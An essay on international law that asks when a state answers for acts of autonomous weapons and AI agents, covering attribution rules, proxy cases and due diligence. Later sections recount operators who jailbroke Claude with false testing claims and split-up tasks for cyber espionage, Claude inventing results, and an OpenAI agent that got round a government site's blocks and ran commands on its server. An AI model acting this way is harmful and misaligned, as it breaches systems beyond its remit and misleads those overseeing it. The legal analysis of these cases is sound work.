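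Later tribunals based the rule on the state's choice to act through other people. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote in *Tadić* (1999) that states which entrust functions to individuals must answer for their acts even when they defy instructions. In *Sarma v Sri Lanka* (2003), which concerned an abduction by an army officer, the UN Human Rights Committee considered it irrelevant that his superiors had not known. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Ilaşcu* (2004), holding that authorities have a duty to impose their will on subordinates and "cannot shelter behind their inability to ensure that it is respected". The Court was interpreting a human rights treaty and had people in mind, but a navy seems to have no better excuse for failing to control its software than for failing to control its sailors.

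### Soldiers who ignored their orders

In 1880 a labourer in Angangueo, a Mexican mining town, quarrelled over wages with an American named John Connelly, who shot and wounded him. About a thousand people surrounded the house where Connelly was sheltering with two other Americans, one of them Henry Youmans. The mayor sent soldiers to end the riot, but they fired on the house and killed one of the Americans. When Connelly and Youmans were forced out, soldiers and rioters killed them too.

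Mexico argued that it was not responsible for soldiers who had acted outside their instructions. A joint claims commission rejected this argument in 1926 and awarded Youmans's son $20,000. It observed that soldiers who injure people or loot are always disobeying some rule set by their superiors, so states would never be liable for such conduct if disobedience made it a private act.

In 1914 two officers demanded gold from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. When they failed to get it, they took him to a barracks and shot him. They were not on a mission, their motive was robbery, and no superior had wanted the killing. In the *Caire* case, a French-Mexican claims commission nevertheless held Mexico responsible in 1929, because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means they had only because of it. Its president, Jan Verzijl, relied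 on what he called objective responsibility, which arises without proof of intent or negligence.

The International Court of Justice applied the same rule on a much larger scale in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Ugandan troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed and tortured civilians and looted the country's natural resources. Uganda pointed out that its president, Yoweri Museveni, had sent a radio message forbidding soldiers to do business there. The Court held that the soldiers' conduct was attributable to Uganda even if they had disobeyed their instructions or exceeded their authority.

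The Court also found no credible evidence that the Ugandan government had a policy of exploiting Congo's resources. In the same judgment, it still held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' looting, because the rule assigns an act to the state whether or not the state wanted it. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, including $60 million for damage to natural resources.

The Court referred to a special rule for war, now in Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, that makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces. According to Gaeta, some commentators read this as covering even what soldiers do as private individuals. One of them, Frits Kalshoven, reasoned that with soldiers at war, it is more likely than with other officials to be unclear whether they are acting officially or privately. The rule would not help State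 B in peacetime.

### Whether a boat can act privately

Franco could attack the consul as a private man because he had a life outside his job. An autonomous patrol boat has no off-duty time or personal motives, and the navy installed or allowed everything on board. So it is hard to say what a private act by the boat would be.

The best candidate is a machine that pursues a goal unrelated to any task its principal gave it. For example, the boat's software might abandon the cutter to collect radar recordings, because its training had somehow rewarded it for gathering data, and ram a fishing boat on the way. State A might compare this with the case of the Iran Air employee, who used the state's equipment for his own purposes.

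The comparison is weak because when a tribunal calls an official's act private, the victim may still be able to sue the official who did it. If the tribunal called the boat's act private, the collision would be attributed to no one. The reasoning in *Tadić* also counts against calling the boat's act private, since the navy chose to entrust a patrol to this software, including whatever behaviour it had learned in training.

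On the instrument view, the question of whether the weapon acted in an official capacity doesn't arise, because equipment has no official or private capacity. Anyone who adopts Pacholska's proposal has to answer it, because Article 7 attributes an organ's excesses to the state only when the organ acts officially. Oddly, treating the weapon as something like an organ could therefore give State A a defence that it would not have if the weapon were merely its property. Pacholska lists adapting the rules on organs to non-human agents among the matters that need further research.

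### Four explanations for the shot

Suppose first that a faulty circuit fired the gun while the software had it set to safe. The shot is State A's act for the same reason as the stray aircraft's intrusion. State A may have an excuse, since Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction, unlike a design flaw, as force majeure. But Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the strict conditions for that excuse when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. Even if the excuse succeeded, the act would still be State A's.

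The result is even clearer if the boat shot at the propellers to keep the cutter in view. A sailor on a crewed boat who did the same under the same order not to fire would be carrying out an official task by forbidden means, and Article 7 would apply directly. It matters little here if Verfassungsblog's contributor is right that Article 7 cannot apply to the boat itself, because the patrol was the navy's conduct under Article 4. Article 7 prevents State A from arguing before an international tribunal that the navy had prohibited firing, even though that order would have protected the operator at a disciplinary hearing.

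The case is harder when the operator has private motives. If an operator on watch stopped a merchant ship, threatened it with the gun and demanded money over the loudspeaker, the case would closely resemble *Caire*, because the operator would be using the navy's authority and a weapon available only through the job. The same is probably true if the operator fired at the cutter during a watch because of a grudge against its captain. The cutter's crew would have seen a naval vessel on patrol, with nothing to suggest a personal quarrel.

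Suppose the operator was off duty, logged in from home with a colleague's password, and used the boat to settle that quarrel. State A could cite *Yeager*, since the operator had no task to perform and had merely got hold of the state's equipment. State B would reply that the boat still looked like a navy boat. Officials in the older cases could put on or take off the signs of office, but a boat in naval colours carries them whoever is at the controls. A tribunal that gave most weight to appearances would attribute the shot to State A, whereas one that looked at what the operator was doing might not. The authorities allow either approach. In any case, State A might be separately responsible for failing to secure the boat's controls.

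The last possibility is that a hacker working for a third country, State C, took over the boat and fired the gun. On the instrument view, the shot was State C's act because State C's agent was using the boat, even though State A owned it. The same would be true if State C's commandos had boarded the boat and aimed the gun by hand. If the hacker was acting for no state, the shot may not be attributable to any state, although State A could still have to answer for its lax security.

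The organ view makes this case unnecessarily hard. Anyone who counts the boat's own conduct as State A's has to explain why it stopped counting when the hacker took over. Article 6, on organs placed at another state's disposal, doesn't explain this, because it concerns organs that a state has lent willingly.

Many intrusions would fall short of a complete takeover. State C might feed the boat false radar signals, so that the boat's own software concluded that the cutter was attacking and fired. A human gunner who shoots because of a faked radar image is still acting for State A, and by analogy the boat's shot would remain State A's act, even if State C were also responsible for its part. Attribution to State A would then depend on whether the intruder replaced the navy's control of the boat or deceived a system that the navy was still running. This distinction is an inference from the general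 rules, and no tribunal has ruled on it. It would be harder to apply if the intruder altered part of the boat's software and left the rest running.

Proof would be difficult in any of these versions. Malik and colleagues quote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, which states that an operation's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that government. An intruder could take over an armed boat with a network connection like any other networked machine, and State B's film of the hull cannot show who was controlling the boat.

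State B might ask a tribunal to draw inferences. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court allowed a state that could not obtain direct proof from another state's territory to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. A navy's control over its own command network is arguably comparable. If State A claimed that someone had hacked the boat but refused to produce the access logs, a tribunal could reasonably hold that against it. Even if State A did produce the logs, it would have had time to edit them first.

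## When a contractor, proxy or private company runs the system

In the second version of the case, a contractor's staff operate the patrol boat. State B can no longer rely on the rule that an organ's conduct is the state's, so it needs another way to attribute the shot to State A. Article 5 applies if State A's law gave the contractor public powers. Article 8 applies if the contractor was acting on State A's instructions or under its direction or control. The difference matters because the shot broke an order, and disobedience can be a good defence for State A under Article 8 but not under Article 5.

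### Public powers in private hands

Article 5 attributes to a state the conduct of a person or body that is not a state organ but that the state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". Chen and colleagues say the state must have conferred the authority explicitly, for example by statute, executive order or contract. The person or body must also have been using that authority, or doing something closely linked to it, and acting officially, not for private ends. Chen and colleagues' examples include a private company that a government hires for national cyber defence.

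International law has no settled definition of governmental authority, so Chen and colleagues use the old distinction between what a state does as a sovereign and what it does as a trader. Trailing a foreign coastguard cutter with an armed boat looks sovereign, since no ordinary business does it. State A's best reply is probably that it bought a commercial product, such as radar tracks and video, and that the contractor carried a gun only to deter pirates. A tribunal would want to read the contract and whatever law allowed a private company to mount a naval gun.

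If Article 5 applies, so does Article 7, and State A is responsible for the forbidden shot just as it would be if the navy's own boat had fired it. State B's lawyers would therefore try Article 5 first. Article 5 is of little use against a state that gives outsiders money and encouragement but no legal powers, as states tend to do with rebels and hackers.

State ownership of the contractor would also not be enough to make its conduct attributable to the state. The International Law Commission noted that international law generally treats companies as separate from their owners. Tribunals have attributed a state-owned company's conduct to the state when the company was exercising public powers, or when the state used its ownership to get a particular result. In one case, a state-owned oil company's seizure of property was not attributed to the state because nobody proved that the state had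 used its ownership to direct the seizure.

### What the United States did for the contras

The leading case on control, *Nicaragua* (1986), arose from a proxy war. In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued, partly over killings, kidnappings and torture by the rebels. The International Court of Justice found that US authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main rebel force. Edgar Chamorro, one of its former leaders, testified that the CIA had chosen or approved its general staff and given the force tactical orders. He said the agency told it not to destroy farms and crops in 1983, then told it to destroy them in 1984.

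The Court first considered whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so firmly under its control, that the law should treat them as a US organ. This test, called complete dependence, is the strictest of the tests. It also has the widest effect, because once a group meets it, everything the group does in that role is the state's act.

The contras did not meet this test. In 1983, a congressional committee had described them as an independent force that the United States could control only by stopping its aid. The Court accepted that the power to stop aid created a potential for control, but it wanted evidence that the United States had used that potential. By Nicaragua's own account, the contras kept fighting after October 1984, when US military aid was no longer authorised.

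The Court then held that, for the particular abuses to count as the United States' acts, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. Paying, training and supplying the contras, and even choosing their targets and planning their whole operation, were not enough, because the contras could have committed the abuses without US control.

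In the same judgment, the Court held the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan waters. People paid by a US agency had laid the mines, and Nicaragua could point to enough to tie their acts to the state: the agency had ordered that specific operation, and US agents had supervised it.

### A looser test, and why the Court rejected it

Thirteen years later, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, because some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended on the answer. The Bosnian Serb forces were formally separate from Yugoslavia, so the tribunal asked how far Yugoslavia controlled them.

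In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the appeals chamber saw no reason for the law to require a high threshold of control "in each and every circumstance". For an organised armed group, it required only overall control. A state would not meet that test by financing and equipping the group, but would if it also helped plan and supervise the group's military operations. A claimant need not connect the state to the particular operation in which the wrong occurred. The chamber kept the stricter test for individuals and for groups without much organisation.

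The two tests came into direct conflict when Bosnia sued Serbia over the massacres at Srebrenica in July 1995. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice (2007) considered extensive evidence that Yugoslavia had supported the Bosnian Serb army. Belgrade had paid the salaries of some of the army's officers, and the army could not have carried out its most important operations without Yugoslav help. A Dutch study concluded that Belgrade had known of the planned attack on Srebrenica.

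The Court found that none of this was enough. The Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed a real, if limited, margin of independence and so ruled out complete dependence. The Court also ruled that a claimant must show that the state had effective control of, or gave instructions for, each operation in which the wrongs took place. Bosnia argued that because genocide is made up of many separate acts, the Court should judge control over the whole campaign, but the Court refused to relax the test. All the indications were that some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. Serbia still lost on a separate ground, because it had not tried to prevent the genocide.

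The Court rejected overall control mainly because a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the test stretched the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". The Court also noted that the tribunal tried individuals, not states, and had not needed to rule on state responsibility to decide Tadić's case. It accepted that the test might well be suitable for classifying a war as international, but said logic does not require the same test for deciding who is responsible for a particular massacre.

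A dissent summarised in the encyclopedia article *Bosnian genocide case* held that effective control is unsuitable when the state and the outsiders share a criminal purpose. If both want the same crime, the state has little need to give orders. According to Chen and colleagues, effective control is still the majority position in case law and scholarship. They also cite statements by Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway that support applying it to cyber operations.

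### When an outsider ignores instructions

Article 8 covers outsiders who are "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. The International Law Commission intended instructions, direction and control as alternatives. A claimant therefore needs to prove only one, but it must relate to the conduct that caused the harm.

Instructions are the simplest case. The state asks an outsider to do something, and the outsider does it as an auxiliary. The instructions need not be detailed, but the conduct has to be traceable to them. Courts have said least about direction, which Chen and colleagues describe as a continuing relationship in which the state leads and the outsider follows, without an express order for each step. They suggest Stuxnet as an example. This malicious software damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges after what was evidently a long project, although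 no one has legally proved which state was behind it. Control here means effective control, in which the state is in charge of the operation from beginning to end and keeps the power to make it fail. A government would have such control if it secretly hired a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, oversaw the work and made sure that the program reached its targets.

When an outsider disobeys, attribution can depend on whether the state only gave instructions or had effective control of the operation. The International Law Commission wrote that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders generally does not take on the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. A tribunal would ask whether the forbidden act was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". But if the state had effective control of the operation, the act remains attributable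 to it even if the outsider ignored a particular instruction.

A navy that gave a contractor a lawful task and did not control how the contractor carried it out may therefore have a defence that it would not have for its own sailors. The Commission's reasoning covers only lawful instructions. The Commission did not explain what happens when a state orders one unlawful act and the outsider commits a different one. Giving that state the same protection would be odd, since it chose to have the law broken.

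### The contractor's boat

State A's navy told the contractor to shadow the cutter and not to fire. Whether the shot is State A's act depends on what else the navy did, and small changes in the arrangement reverse the answer. The table shows five possible arrangements.

| What the navy did | What State B would rely on | Is the forbidden shot State A's act? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the firm part of the navy's patrol duties, under State A's law | Article 5, with Article 7 | Yes, if the firm was on patrol at the time |
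| Set up the firm and makes all its decisions for it | Complete dependence | Yes, because the firm counts as an organ |
| Ordered this voyage and left the rest to the firm | Instructions | Probably not, unless the shot was incidental to the mission |
| Put an officer in the firm's control room to run this voyage | Effective control | Yes, despite the order |
| Equipped the firm and helped to plan and supervise its patrols in general | Overall control | No under *Bosnian Genocide*, though perhaps yes under *Tadić* |

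The third arrangement is the hardest to judge. If the boat shot at the cutter's propellers to keep up with it, the shot served the mission, and State B could call it incidental. State A would answer that the navy had considered using the gun and ruled it out, so firing clearly went beyond what the navy had asked for. State A seems to have the better argument, because otherwise a state could never limit what it asks an outsider to do. But the argument holds only if the order was sincere. If someone in the navy had let the contractor know that a shot would be welcome, the navy's real instruction was to fire.

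The two courts would disagree about the fifth arrangement if the company counts as an organised armed group. State A would then be responsible under the looser test but not under the stricter one. It is unclear whether a company with a few armed boats does count, because the tribunal in *Tadić* was dealing with armies and militias.

State B can make none of these arguments about the private firm's boat, because no official ordered, paid for or helped with the voyage. The shot would become State A's act only if State A later adopted it as its own.

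### The operators who used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of outsiders using an autonomous agent against foreign targets. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude, its AI model, to break into computer networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

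The operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. People also had to approve the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and they made the final decision on what data to take.

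Article 8 applies to a "person or group of persons" acting for a state, so here it concerns only the relationship between China and the operators. Almost all of Anthropic's evidence is about a separate relationship, the one between the operators and Claude.

On the first, Anthropic called the operators a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its grounds. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) refers more loosely to "China-linked groups". Neither phrase corresponds to a legal test, and "sponsored" could describe any of three relationships. If the operators were intelligence officers, they were a state organ and Article 4 would apply. If they worked for a company that a ministry had hired to break into these particular networks, China would probably be responsible under Article 8. If they were freelancers who received money and then picked their own targets, their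 conduct would not be attributable to China, because Chen and colleagues list funding, tools, shelter and general support as insufficient.

The second relationship is much clearer. The intrusions were the operators' acts, because the operators picked each target, authorised each break-in and could have stopped at any approval point. Claude did most of the work, but that makes little difference, just as it made little difference to the mining of Nicaragua's waters that the American supervisors did not handle the mines. Nor does it matter that the operators had given Claude a false account of the job. A complete log of their prompts would probably prove that the intrusions were their acts, though it might contain nothing about who employed them.

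The distinction also helps if the model strays. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes invented results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Suppose that it had instead wandered from an approved target into the network of a hospital that no one had chosen. The operators would still have been running the system that did it. A state that had hired them to enter one named network, however, could argue that the hospital was never part of the operation it had ordered. Delegation to a machine thus gives the state a further argument, even when the people it hired have no such excuse themselves. (Whether spying on a foreign network in peacetime breaks international law at all is disputed, so State responsibility might fail for that reason too.)

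### Prompts, limits and off-switches

A state can also influence an outsider's system directly, by writing its prompt (the instructions given to an AI model), setting limits on its behaviour or keeping the power to switch it off. No court has decided whether any of these amounts to effective control of an operation, but *Nicaragua* offers some useful comparisons.

A prompt that names a target and a task for one voyage is an instruction in the ordinary sense. Many prompts, however, are standing guidance, like the manual the CIA gave to the contras in 1983. The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians, but it also discussed shooting people who tried to leave a captured town and advised "neutralizing" selected judges and officials in front of a crowd. According to a congressional committee, its original purpose was to moderate the rebels' behaviour. The International Court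 of Justice treated the manual as the United States' own conduct, for which the country might be directly responsible, but did not use it to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. By analogy, a ministry whose general prompt told a contractor's whole fleet to be "assertive" with foreign vessels might be responsible for encouraging trouble but not for each shot.

Setting limits is weaker evidence of control. If State A's coastal authority requires every uncrewed boat to stay below a certain speed and outside certain waters, it restricts the voyages without directing any of them. Limits might come closer to direction if they left the boat only one possible course. Even then, State B would have to show that the navy set them for the voyage in question, because planning the contras' whole operation was not enough in *Nicaragua*.

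An off-switch is like the power to cut off the contras' aid: it gives its holder potential control, but the Court wanted evidence that control had been used. Csernatoni and Pawlak reported in July 2026 that a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. The US government had something like an off-switch for a private company's systems. If having an off-switch amounted to effective control, every break-in by anyone using those models before the order would have been an act of the United States, which is why the law needs to require evidence of use. Anthropic could also cut off the operators of a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, and it banned their accounts as it found them over ten days, but nobody would say that Anthropic had been running the campaign.

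An off-switch is stronger evidence of control when combined with other forms of control. Chen and colleagues describe effective control as including the power to frustrate the operation, so a state without a working switch may not have effective control. If a naval officer wrote the contractor's orders for this voyage, set the boat's limits and watched the live video with a finger on the stop button, the state would appear to have control from beginning to end. The case for control would be weaker if the gun turned and fired within a second, because the officer could not have pressed the button in time, though State B could still cite the orders and the limits as evidence of control.

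If the navy writes the prompt itself and sends it straight to the boat, while the contractor's staff only keep the engines running, Article 8 fits badly because no person outside the state is acting on the navy's instructions. The navy is more naturally described as using a borrowed boat, in which case Article 4 applies and the order not to fire gives State A no defence. This inference from the general rules suggests that a state may lose the benefit of hiring a contractor if it bypasses the contractor's staff and controls the software directly.

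### Adopting an act afterwards

Under Article 11, a state can make someone else's act its own by acknowledging and adopting it. The main example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The militants who took the building were not acting for Iran at that stage, though Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then announced that the occupation would continue to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. In a 1980 judgment, which the International Law Commission quotes, the International Court of Justice held that this approval and "the decision to perpetuate" the situation had turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

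The Commission required adoption to be clear and unequivocal, noting that governments often approve of other people's conduct in a general sense without taking responsibility for it. When Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that the government was involved. The Commission thought Israel's later conduct might nevertheless amount to adoption. A government can also condemn conduct without admitting responsibility for it. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Bosnia relied on a 2005 declaration in which the government in Belgrade condemned the Srebrenica killings, but the International Court of Justice considered it a political statement and not an admission.

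After the private firm's boat fired, State A's president might call the firm's owners patriots. That would infuriate State B, but it would not make the shot State A's act. Iran's leaders could prolong an occupation that was still under way, but a single shot is over at once, so State A would have to adopt it in words or by some unmistakable act. The Commission accepted that a state may take responsibility for conduct it disapproved of and had tried to prevent, so adopting the shot would not necessarily mean that State A had wanted it.

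An intrusion into a network is more like the embassy case, because it can continue for months. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams after getting what they wanted. If one of those teams belonged to a state's intelligence service, that team's use of the access would be the state's act, whoever had first broken in. It is less certain whether the state had also adopted the original break-in. Chen and colleagues cite a suggestion that a state may adopt a private operation by using its cyber forces to protect it from attempts to stop it, but they say that merely benefiting from an operation is not enough.

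### Whether the rules reward distance

A government can deliberately stay just short of the effective control that *Nicaragua* requires for state responsibility. Chen and colleagues report the criticism that states plan or assist cyber operations this way to get the benefits without the legal consequences. Autonomous systems make the incentive worse because supervision, one of the main ways to prevent accidents, is also what creates effective control. A navy that pays a contractor without supervising it may avoid the responsibility for a voyage that it would take on by putting an officer in the contractor's control room.

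The usual reply is that looser tests would blame states for things they did not do. This matters in practice because attribution also affects whether the injured state may lawfully take countermeasures. If the navy had only equipped the firm and helped to plan its patrols, the overall control test could allow State B to retaliate against State A for a shot that State A had forbidden and could not stop. The International Court of Justice addressed the most blatant evasion by treating an outsider as a state organ if it depends completely on the state and its independence is purely fictitious. But that requires exceptional proof, and a moderately careful government can avoid such a finding by leaving its proxies a few real choices.

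Chen and colleagues think that overall control could become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states act on it and accept it as law, but that this has not happened yet. They doubt that it would solve the problem, because many hacker groups are too loosely organised to meet the test, and some follow a state's wishes out of shared ideology without taking orders.

That weakens the case for changing the test. Companies are organised enough for the looser overall control test to apply to them, but Article 5 already covers many of those that do a government's work, even when they disobey. The gap is widest for freelance hackers whom a state pays and shelters but does not command, and the overall control test would miss many of them too. A claimant would do better to ask what the state could have done to stop them.

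## What a state owes when it did not direct the system

No official ordered the private firm's voyage, so the shot is not State A's act under any of the rules on attribution. State B may still have a claim if State A's officials failed to take the reasonable steps to stop the firm that due diligence requires. If harbour officials watched an armed, uncrewed boat leave port and did nothing, State A is responsible for their inaction, though the shot remains the firm's act. It doesn't matter much that nobody decided to fire, because the claim is about what human officials failed to do.

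One of the oldest cases also began with a private ship, a steamer that a shipyard near Liverpool was finishing for the Confederacy in 1862. American diplomats told the British government what the ship was for, but officials hesitated, and it sailed before they could detain it. As the *Alabama*, it went on to capture or burn more than 60 American merchant ships. Arbitrators in Geneva held in 1872 that Britain had not used due diligence, and Britain paid $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders. The arbitrators could hold Britain liable without treating the captures as British acts. The award is imperfect evidence of customary international law, however, because the two governments had agreed by treaty on the rules that the arbitrators would apply.

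### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania argued that it had not known about the mines. Britain suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the International Court of Justice found the evidence too weak for so grave a charge and never established who had laid them.

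The court therefore had to decide what Albania knew. The judges refused to presume knowledge merely because Albania controlled the waters, but they allowed Britain to prove it by inference, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. They relied on two groups of facts.

The first piece of evidence was Albania's behaviour. Its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers that May, and it had insisted that foreign ships ask permission before passing, so it was evidently watching the strait closely. After the explosions it protested about the British minesweeping but opened no inquiry into who had laid the mines. The second piece of evidence came from naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast. They concluded that sentries at the normal posts would have noticed a minelaying operation.

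The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned shipping in general and the approaching warships in particular. It based its decision partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against other states' rights. Even if the mines had been laid the night before, Albania had time to send a warning, because lookouts had spotted the ships nearly two hours before the first explosion. Albania had to pay about £844,000.

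State B could build a similar case about the boat by asking who works at the port, what they can see from their windows and whether anyone logged the departure. This is much harder for a cyber agent, because a data centre looks the same from the road whether the agent inside is attacking a foreign ministry or summarising invoices.

### Srebrenica and the duty to prevent

In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court did not attribute the Srebrenica killings to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent them. The Court said that a state must try to prevent genocide but need not succeed. The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. How much the state must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, and therefore on its distance from the events and its links with those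 people. Belgrade's leaders may not have known that a genocide was planned, but given their close links to the Bosnian Serb army, they could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk. Serbia could not show that it had taken any step to prevent the killings. The Court did not accept as a defence that a real effort might have failed, because several states together might have succeeded where one could not.

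The same uncertainty did help Serbia on compensation. Bosnia had not proved that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide, so the Court awarded no money and treated its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy.

The judges in Serbia's case also warned that they were interpreting one convention, not setting out a general law of prevention. A duty about stray patrol boats may not extend beyond a state's borders as the duty to prevent genocide does. The case is still useful against governments that keep their distance from proxies, because paying and sheltering a group makes it hard for a government to claim that it knew nothing and had no influence, even if that support falls short of effective control.

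### The elements, at sea and online

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out the duty for cyberspace in two rules. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for those states. Rule 7 requires the state to take all measures feasible in the circumstances to end such operations. A claim based on these rules has five elements, most of which also apply at sea.

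The first is a link to the state's territory or jurisdiction. The private firm's boat left from State A's port, but it fired on the high seas. If the boat is registered in State A, the law of the sea requires State A to exercise jurisdiction and control over it wherever it goes. If it is registered elsewhere, State B has to rely on what happened in port.

State A must also have known, or been in a position where it should have known. The Tallinn experts accepted constructive knowledge, meaning that a state is treated as knowing what a reasonable state in its position would have noticed. But they did not accept a general duty to monitor networks. These two views are hard to combine, because a government that monitors very little will also have less that it should have noticed.

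The harm must be serious. The experts did not require physical damage, but they thought inconvenience or minor disruption would not be enough. A damaged cutter and two wounded sailors would probably qualify, but a shot that missed might not.

A state's capacity limits what others can demand of it. State A would owe less if it had one launch and a part-time harbourmaster than if it had a modern navy in the same port. It would also owe little if the boat fired within a minute of turning towards the cutter and nobody ashore had earlier warning.

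The last element is whether the state took reasonable measures. If port officials saw a gun on an uncrewed boat with no permit, they could have held the boat at the quay. If they learned of the gun an hour after departure, they could have ordered the firm to recall the boat and radioed the cutter a warning much like the one Albania failed to give. Most of the Tallinn experts limited the duty to operations that are under way or that someone has taken material steps to carry out. On their view, State A need not have a licensing system for armed boats before the first one sails, though it would be wise to set one up before another does.

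Due diligence also matters for the contractor's boat. Suppose the navy ordered the voyage and left the rest to the contractor. That arm's-length arrangement probably means the forbidden shot is not State A's act, but it does little to help State A plead ignorance, because its own navy knew that the boat was armed and where it was going.

### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

States disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation online. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Costa Rica hold that it is. In 2019, the Dutch government described it as an obligation in its own right whose violation can be an internationally wrongful act. The African Union and the European Union each endorsed the duty in a common position published in 2024.

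The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have also denied or doubted that a binding due diligence rule exists for cyberspace. New Zealand added that any such rule should apply only to states with actual knowledge.

The sceptics' best evidence is a report that a United Nations group of government experts agreed on in 2015. The group wrote that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, but listed this among voluntary, non-binding norms. Britain has argued that states would hardly call something voluntary if they already considered it law.

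Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias gave the main reply in "Cyber Due Diligence" (2021). They argued that no special cyber rule is necessary because several older duties, including the one in *Corfu Channel*, already apply regardless of the technology. These duties overlap, and each has its own threshold. This argument seems more persuasive than looking for a single new customary rule, but a claimant must still show which duty covers the harm, and a court might well want evidence that states accept the result.

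Australia's position falls between the two camps. Australia stated in its 2017 cyber strategy that a state that knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should take reasonable steps to do so". That wording would be a problem for Australia in a case about a private company, because an intrusion that is not attributable to any state is not, strictly speaking, an internationally wrongful act. The Tallinn experts avoided the problem by also covering private operations that would have been wrongful if the territorial state had carried them out.

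The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion explained in some detail what diligence involves, but it did not settle the dispute because it concerned environmental harm. States need rules that bind private operators, and must take account of scientific information, international standards and their own capabilities. They may also have to assess risks in advance and notify and consult other states. The Court called for a stringent standard on climate because the threatened harm is so serious.

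If a government accepted a duty for AI like the one for cross-border pollution, it would have to regulate developers before any particular operation began, which is much more than Rule 7 requires. The analogy has some force, since dangerous testing, like pollution, is a private activity that a state can license and inspect. But the environmental duty rests on decades of treaties and judgments, and there is no comparable body of law on AI agents.

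### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that nobody had told it to attack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the first official account at a press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said OpenAI researchers had been using an internal model to look up public information on medical spending. The site blocked the agent repeatedly, but the agent found a way around the blocks.

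Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's later email said the model found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

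OpenAI found the incident in August, during a review of its models' past behaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the date as 11 August. The company took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

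Some of the delay was therefore Australia's own. Albanese complained about the public mailbox, and a phone call would certainly have been better, but the address existed for reports of this kind. He has a stronger complaint about the month before the email. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that it had been validating the facts and working out what the model had accessed. The company's spokesperson also said, "our models took actions we did not intend".

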